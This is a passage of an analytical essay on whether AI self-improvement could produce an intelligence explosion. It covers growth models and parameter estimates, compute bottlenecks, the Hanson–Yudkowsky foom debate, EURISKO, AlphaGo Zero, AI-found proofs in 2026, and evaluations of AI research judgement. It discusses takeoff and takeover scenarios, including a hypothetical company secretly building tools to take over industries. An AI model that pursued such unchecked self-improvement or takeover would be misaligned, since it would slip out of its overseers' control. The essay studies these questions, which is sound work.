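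Let T_n be the generation time of the nth round, and let ΔA_n be the improvement that this round brings. Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total;
- the improvements ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to an infinite total.

A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, so for A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before it, and their improvements must add up to infinity. A fixed generation time rules this out because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date. Shorter and shorter rounds can fail too. If they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, so A stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many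 fit into one year, and A becomes infinite by the end of it if the improvements also add up to infinity.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. In the model, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI running on those computers takes over the engineering. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, and computers become infinitely fast at the end of year four.

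If no doubling can take less than three months, which is about how long the largest training runs take today, the first three doublings still finish after 2, 3 and 3.5 years. The fourth and fifth take three months each, so the fifth finishes at the end of year four, when the original model reaches infinity. After that, computers double in speed four times a year, becoming sixteen times faster annually. By the end of year ten they have doubled 29 times and are about half a billion times as fast as at the start. Human engineers working at their old pace would have managed five doublings, a factor of 32.

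So a sceptic who proves that growth can't be infinite has not shown that it will be slow.

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is likely. Some feedback loops already take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the program that hands it tasks and tools. But that program is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and improvements to it would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. He therefore expects that in an explosion, progress would speed up while generation times were falling, settle into a much faster exponential once they reached the floor, and finally level off as the AI approached some limit.

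This also makes it hard to recognise an explosion while it is happening, because the theorem concerns the whole growth curve and observers only ever see part of it. Some measure of AI ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern can continue forever without reaching infinity, though people who saw those three months might well conclude that it was heading there.

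### Estimates of λ and β

One can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. When software efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. If efficiency doubles twice in the time research labour takes to double once, r is 2.

Researchers have done this for several areas of computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with those of Eth and Davidson, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025):

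| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

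Most of the central values are above the threshold of 1, which favours acceleration, but most of the ranges include 1 as well.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results over three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The exponent is then 1.39, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every four and a half months. Starting from that rate, and assuming full automation with no other bottleneck, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

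The value of λ, which is supposed to measure crowding among researchers, looks wrong because it can't exceed 1 in Jones's theory. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though they never got in one another's way and each newcomer made the others more productive. We can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, so if we lower λ to 1, we should also lower β, from 1.01 to 0.72. Research then reaches ten times today's pace after about 23 months. Lowering λ alone would leave the loop just short of the threshold, but it would also change the ratio. If the ratio is right, correcting λ doesn't overturn the estimate.

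The ratio has its own problems. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who publish in a field, but the boundaries of a field are unclear. More seriously, as Chan and colleagues point out, the historical data come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains mainly when computing power is plentiful. If more computing power made past software look better than it was, r would be lower in an explosion that had to run on a fixed stock of machines. The same difficulty affects measurements of recent progress at Anthropic. The essay *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute this progress to faster-growing spending on computers.

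Tadepalli's sources show how much this could matter. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular inventions, and traced nearly all of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose value depends on scale. The other changes made software only about 2.6 times as efficient. In another study, Gundlach and colleagues used the falling prices of openly available models to estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability falls by about two-thirds each year. The number of research staff at leading companies has lately grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing each study's rate of efficiency growth by the growth rate of research staff implies an r of about 0.1 for the first study and about 1.4 for the second.

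The low figure is probably too pessimistic, because a company that stops buying computers still has the enormous number it already owns, and an invention that works well at large scale will work well on those. But the comparison explains why Tadepalli finds that the speed of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than all other inputs combined.

The value of r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after pretraining, and these now matter a great deal. Nobody has measured λ and β well yet, though it is possible to do so.

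### Whether experiments run short of computing power

So far C has only run the AI researchers. They also need computers for their experiments, and an AI company can't create more of those by improving its software. What happens next depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, thinking and experiments can replace each other fairly well, but if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

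As an illustration, suppose labour and experiments count equally, and a company increases its research labour while its computers stay the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | Research output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

In the first row, a million AI researchers for every human can at most double the rate of research, because most of them are waiting for computers. In the last row, the shortage of computers hardly matters.

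In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour and computing power substitute for each other. They fitted two versions of the model. In one, the two looked like good substitutes, but in the second, almost no substitution was possible.

The disagreement is about how large an experiment needs to be. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest models effectively larger. If a useful experiment must always be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest model, a company can run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is probably impossible under those conditions. It remains possible if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that stay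 small. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones with some success, although an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. More research could improve those predictions, so AI researchers may be able to ease the bottleneck.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies partly avoid this problem by letting models practise on tasks whose results a computer can check easily and reliably. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, but a lot of biology, for instance, does not.

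Assumptions about substitution also explain some surprisingly low thresholds. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model in which automating just 13% of tasks is enough for fully explosive growth. This number assumes an elasticity of 1, as in the middle row of the table, so the work only humans can do never becomes a ceiling. The article accepts that such ceilings are probably important in reality. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that with these bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less and less, and growth trails off. The article responds that companies could offset this by automating new tasks quickly enough. That is mathematically correct, but it means the outcome depends on the speed of automation, which the 13% threshold doesn't measure.

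### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the basic equation, ten doublings of A give a company about a thousand times as many AI researchers, but none more intelligent than before. Ord says that such models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and that we still lack a real model of an intelligence explosion. He regards the models as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more effective.

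This seems a reasonable bound on the amount of research, but it leaves open whether superintelligence follows. Ord himself doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current AI designs good at everything, because they learn best when a computer can score their answers. They might stop improving at tasks where nobody can define a reliable score.

Tadepalli starts from a similar worry. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is hard to believe, so Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research an AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

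An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computers over more and more tasks and gains no additional AI labour. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1.

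Tadepalli bases the return for capability on time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon as the time a skilled human would need for tasks the AI completes half the time. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to additional computing power, then uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table above. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them.

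The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could well be the tightest bottleneck. The estimate for capability also assumes that real research contains the same mix of short and long tasks as 96 test tasks, and that length is what makes a task hard. These figures are therefore least informative about the part of research that most depends on judgement, choosing a direction. That choice can take an afternoon, but making it well is much harder than many tasks that take a month. If an AI became better than any human at it, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency on one task.

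### Is the loop too weak by a factor of five?

In September 2026 the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He estimates how much of each gain survives diminishing returns at each step of the loop. He relies largely on figures that AI companies have published about their own work, while the estimates of r above rely mostly on the history of whole fields.

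On the simplest reading, this means that each improvement leads to further improvement a tenth to a fifth as large. Yudkowsky's compiler, which made itself 20% faster and then stalled at 25%, had a feedback loop of the same strength. Such a loop would add at most a quarter to the progress people were making anyway.

Naam emphasises a figure from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held in general, doubling the amount of AI work would yield about 7% more experiments. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a follow-up from October, Naam calls the whole calculation a tentative calibration and says he will revise it as new data arrive.

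The number of experiments is a poor measure of research, though. If a company has limited computing power, researchers with better tools may run the same number of experiments but choose them more carefully. People also use more tokens because tokens get cheaper. And the data describe humans working with AI assistants, whereas Eth and Davidson, like Chan and colleagues, ask what happens after AI has replaced the humans. The loop could be far too weak for an explosion today and strong enough then, because L = CA becomes true only once AI does the research by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists that METR (2026) introduces in a note, examines several simple models of this transition. Citing it, Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, but newer systems are probably getting close.

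Naam argues that full automation wouldn't remove the diminishing returns. In his second essay, he objects that Eth and Davidson assume twice as many researchers will write twice as many papers, and that Chan and colleagues assume an even larger effect. In the experiments he reviews, teams of AI agents working in parallel get through many problems faster, but they become only slightly better at solving harder ones. Their success rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. This would prevent the loop from sustaining an explosion, because with log L in place of L^λ in the basic equation, growth eventually slows for any β above zero.

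However, the experiments use copies of a single model, whereas in an explosion each generation would be better as well as more numerous. Some research also consists of separate jobs that a thousand agents can divide among themselves. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam replies, correctly, that we can't tell from this number what each agent contributed. We would have learned much more from a run with a hundred agents on the same problem.

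Another Noahpinion essay, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, collects further arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson assume this too, as do Chan and colleagues, so the finding doesn't settle their disagreement with Naam, which is about whether AI labour can grow fast enough to compensate.

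The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that it can, because AI already works about ten times as fast as people and doesn't stop for nights or weekends, so one automated researcher could do about fifty times as much in a week as a human. Naam's experiments don't test the advantage of having faster researchers rather than more of them. Fifty researchers working in parallel will duplicate some of one another's work, but a single researcher who works fifty times as fast can learn from each result before starting the next experiment. λ should therefore be close to 1 for extra speed. The advantage shrinks when each result takes weeks to arrive, because a faster researcher spends more of that time waiting.

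Finding out who is right would require knowing how AI companies divide their research spending between people, computers for experiments and computers that run AI researchers, and how changing those proportions affects progress. Most such figures exist only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them.

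## What past self-improving programs and sudden gains show

For decades, programmers have written software that works on itself, and some software has surpassed the best humans at a task within days. Both sides of the debate over fast takeoff cite these cases. The records of them are largely public, unlike most figures from inside AI companies.

### Loops that ran down

Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler, whose gains level off at 25%, is a thought experiment with invented numbers. A real optimising compiler would stop improving sooner. When it compiles itself, the new copy runs faster but produces the same output as before, so compiling itself again changes nothing. To get any feedback, Yudkowsky had to imagine a compiler that always runs out of time before trying all its optimisations, so that a faster copy gets through more of them.

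The arithmetic applies to any loop of this kind. If the first gain is 20% and each later gain is a fraction k of the one before, the gains add up to 20% / (1 − k):

- If k is 0.2, the total is 25%.
- If k is 0.5, the total is 40%.
- If k is 0.9, the total is 200%.
- If k is 1 or more, there is no limit.

The compiler's k is small because the compiler has no model of what a program is for. It can't replace a poor method with a better one, and it applies only the kinds of optimisation its programmers included. We therefore can't infer from this example what k would be for an AI that understands the code it is changing.

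EURISKO is better evidence because it was a real program. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it out of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some of them proposed new heuristics, and they could work on any rule in the program, including themselves. For instance, EURISKO started with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat said most of the intellectual effort went into finding a notation in which the rules could change one another, usually without breaking.

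Lenat applied EURISKO to chip design and to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The program became Traveller champion without ever having played a human. But Lenat had helped it by pruning its rules, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. Eventually the program's changes to itself stopped leading to enough further changes, and he couldn't get it to improve any further.

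Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most possibilities. Its changes were either blind, like mutations, or the product of simple fixed procedures, so it searched slowly. Lenat thought it lacked ordinary knowledge. He reasoned that a program learns by connecting new things to what it already knows, and EURISKO knew very little. He spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky considered this a waste of Lenat's life, because he thought an AI needs a way to produce such facts for itself.

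Each of them was partly right. As Lenat might have expected, language models became far more capable as they absorbed enormous amounts of ordinary knowledge, but they learned it from text, and hand-entered facts contributed almost nothing. Nobody ran EURISKO with ten times the knowledge to see whether it would stall later, so we can't say which shortage stopped it. But we do know that a program can have full access to its own rules and still run out of useful things to do with them.

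### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI published in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a fast takeoff within a single project. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a foom to take weeks or hours.

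Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that tools have always helped to make better tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three bursts in all of history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

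Hanson's real-life example of an UberTool was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. If a few key insights were enough for a takeoff, Engelbart had them years before almost anyone else. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

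Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. His essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) gives the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends that too. His total earnings still grow linearly, now by $100,500 a year. If he instead started with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% a year and double about every 17 years. On this view, a computer mouse is like the single bond, because it makes its inventors a little more productive but doesn't design better mice.

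Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of a feedback loop by adding some of its output from outside and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been given sealed computers from 2018, or made to use computers from 1998, not much would have changed, and a doubling that normally took eighteen months might have taken seventeen or nineteen. But if the engineers were software running on Intel's chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

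The test is a good one, but Yudkowsky's guess about Intel was probably wrong. A reader who had worked there replied that chip design relied so heavily on simulation that computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. Progress in manufacturing needed physical experiments, many of which would not speed up. Yudkowsky answered that he had had no idea how much Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips. Nobody could have discovered just by thinking about feedback loops in general that the loop was strong in design but weak in manufacturing.

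Hanson objected that things can improve one another in a loop without growth speeding up, and that Yudkowsky's model left out what even the simplest models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving AIs would not take off. He added that if returns are poor enough, a system that depends on its own output grows more slowly than one that doesn't. By this point they were disagreeing about the strength of the loop, which economists now try to estimate with λ and β.

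Hanson and Yudkowsky also read the history of growth differently. Hanson counts the rise of humans, farming and industry as the great transitions. He noted that farmers and industrialists never eliminated their rivals as thoroughly as early life seems to have done, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking between competitors. Yudkowsky thought farming was too small a change for the list. He focused on changes to whatever does the innovating, above all the arrival of human brains. There are only three or four cases, each different from the others, which is too little evidence to determine who is right.

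### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have brains about a quarter the size of ours and share about 95% of our genetic material, but their ability to do science isn't proportional to either figure. A chimpanzee couldn't do a year of a person's work in four years, or even in four thousand. Yudkowsky concludes that improving a mind's design is different from making it faster or adding more minds. If he is right, models based only on how many AI researchers a company can run leave out the most important kind of progress.

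There are two reasons to be careful about extending this to AI. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated six or seven million years ago, roughly 250,000 human generations, so the case is weak evidence about what could happen in a week. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has also pointed out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology. They may be bad at both for that reason, and a modest change in what evolution selected for could then bring a huge improvement. AI companies deliberately train their models for the abilities they want, so they are less likely to miss such an easy improvement.

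Culture is the other complication, as Chollet argued. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, cities or physics, so most of the practical difference between a modern engineer and a chimpanzee has built up since then. That fits Hanson's account of progress through thousands of small insights. But chimpanzees have had just as long and accumulated very little, so something about human brains must have made the accumulation possible.

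The comparison supports the claim that a limited change in design can produce an enormous difference in ability. It is not evidence of a self-improvement loop, because humans did not design their own brains and have barely begun to alter them.

### Three days of Go

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, did run a loop, and a very fast one. It began with the rules of Go and random play, without studying any human games. Each round had three stages:

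1. A neural network looked at a position, suggested moves and estimated who was winning.
2. A search program used those suggestions to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations for each move, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice.
3. DeepMind's software then trained the network to choose what the search had chosen, and to predict who had actually won the game.

The improved network made the next search better, and the loop continued. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, or about 19 a second. It then won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered opening sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and dropped some for others that it found more effective.

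AlphaGo Zero's success refutes the claim that superhuman skill always needs human examples or years of experience. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the training loop improved only the program's play. DeepMind's engineers had designed the network, the search and the training method, and those designs didn't change during the run. When they wanted a stronger player, they built a network twice as deep and trained it for 40 days. Like EURISKO, AlphaGo Zero worked within limits that people had set, though its limits turned out to be far above human level.

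### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is much broader than Go, a game with a few simple rules, but AI's progress there has been almost as abrupt. In mid-2025 the best models matched the world's strongest high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by the start of December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. AI did more than find counterexamples to conjectures. OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of them as counterexamples.

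The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number X, and the hypothesis implies that its error is never much larger than the square root of X. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and we now know that the formula's error there is at most about 1.1 million.

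Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of solutions an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

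Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. To check whether a polynomial's zero is repeated, one differentiates the polynomial, but a whole number such as 7 can't be differentiated. In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude got around this. He had been combining two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. There they tried chaining together "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, so that each lift would do the job of one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using √X lifts for primes up to X. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

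The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. SBS broke down its 175,187 files in *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026) and found that analytic number theory, the field that usually studies the problem, made up only 0.5% of the total size, while arithmetic and algebraic geometry made up 23%. Few humans could have applied so many distant fields to one problem. Much of the code was padding, though, and people soon cut it to 76,000 lines.

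Forecasters did not expect this so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still about 2035 shortly before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s in July. This is a large counterexample to Brooks's examples of people expecting too much of AI.

The episode also gives some support to both sides of the 2008 debate. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis. One company built on another's published work and checked the result with a library of mathematics that a large community had assembled, which is how Hanson said innovation works. But the work took six weeks, and one AI supplied many of the decisive ideas, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

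### From proofs to AI research

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Much of AI research is testable in this sense. AI has already produced a series of major results in theoretical computer science, the field closest to pure mathematics.

The money and time each test takes matter, however. OpenAI gave an AI model about 4,000 open problems and got 372 results. According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of those results are full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at between $100 and $1,000. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, a full solution would cost about $17,000 at most. A method that fails 94% of the time therefore works very well for mathematics, but it would work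 poorly for research in which each attempt takes a three-month training run. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned from 19 games a second. Slow tests are less of a problem where small experiments can stand in for large ones.

Those who doubt the carry-over also point out that people still choose the problems. The AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), that a mathematician solves a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas". He said this in June, before the most impressive proofs, but those proofs don't really answer his objection, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis and the initial line of attack. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures are limited, and that mathematicians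 find new ones by struggling with the old ones and developing a taste for what to try next. It argues that an AI that only answers questions will use up the supply. AI research has no list of 4,000 agreed problems, and whether AI can find its own has to be tested on open-ended research.

The Defector essay also places the sciences on a scale from deduction to experiment, and predicts that AI will advance fastest at the deductive end. Physicists still need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories. AI research falls somewhere in the middle. Its experiments run on computers instead of in a laboratory, but their results don't follow from axioms.

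Sudden superhuman ability has precedents in Go and number theory, and anyone who calls it magic has to account for them. A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement needs separate evidence, because winning at Go or proving a theorem doesn't make the next AI better at building its successor.

One of the October results could have done so. AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and columns. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model found a method whose number of steps grows only as n^2.25. Ignoring constant multipliers, this would mean about 180 times fewer steps for a grid with a thousand rows. But those multipliers can be enormous, and so far nobody has found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

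## Tests of whether AI has the judgement research needs

Research judgement is the practical half of wisdom, and AI researchers usually call it "taste". Most people who work with AI have an opinion about how much taste it has, but users can be badly wrong about what AI does for them.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with sixteen experienced programmers working on open-source projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR (2025) thought the finding that people misjudge their own speedup was much more robust than the slowdown.

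The slowdown finding is now out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The real gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR is redesigning the study because it has become hard to find programmers who are willing to work without AI.

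The trial measured programming speed, not judgement, but it is still a good reason to prefer tests graded by someone other than the user.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such test, the shadow evaluation. An AI agent gets the central question of a paper that researchers have written but not yet made public, so it can't have seen the answer in training or find it online. The agent does its own research and writes its own paper. The researchers, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

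Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credits to run the model, more credits for experiments, and access to the open web. The authors gave its paper on the first question 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and its paper on the second 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject".

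The agents fell short, but they handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and both graders said these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

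Both agents went wrong after early experiments gave weak or mixed results. The agent working on personas had planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but it tried one, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue in its paper that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

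Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked test cases. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents responded to serious and minor complaints in much the same way, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also finished with more than half of their credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

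Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they published the reviews and most of the logs so others could check their interpretation. More importantly, nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. A good researcher might also have failed to produce a publishable paper in that time, though probably not because they stopped early.

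The study shows that an agent can do all the engineering in a research project and still fail because it lacks judgement. More than one model failed this way. Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its maker's software, and it made most of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody has published a shadow evaluation of them yet.

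### Choosing between ideas

Part of judgement is recognising the better of two ideas before anyone has tried them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, chose the same one 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance.

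Several models that scored near chance were among the most capable available at the time, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a somewhat different skill, but it supports the same conclusion.

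Even the 60% may be partly luck. Random guessing would score that well on 92 independent pairs about 3% of the time, and any of the 19 models could have been lucky. However, Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest thinking effort and gained as much from extra thinking in a second version of the test, so it probably has a little of the ability being tested.

The human figure should also be read with care, because Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. Experts therefore have hardly any shared judgement for an AI to match on an ordinary pair of proposals. They do agree on the clear cases, where the models still fall short.

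TASTE doesn't show whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. Opinions about untried ideas can mislead. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites work by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which expert reviewers rated AI's ideas as more novel than people's, but AI's advantage disappeared when researchers tried the ideas.

Kanke avoided this problem by testing every proposal. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, working either alone or as a team of copies. For each paper, each model or team proposed five small experiments, predicted their outcomes and ranked the five. Another AI then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Three AI auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

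The models were much better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the first experiment the model wrote down. The models' reading and searching had apparently taught them little about what would work, because their predictions were no more accurate, as far as Kanke could measure, than those of a fresh copy that had seen only the paper and the five proposals.

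The total of 194 could be too high, since AI did the auditing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell good ideas from bad ones, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals taken from conference submissions. According to Kanke, the models showed a strong bias towards approval.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the scientific literature as it stood in 2025, with what research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, the test partly rewards predicting fashions, so a proposal better than anything people tried in 2026 would have scored badly.

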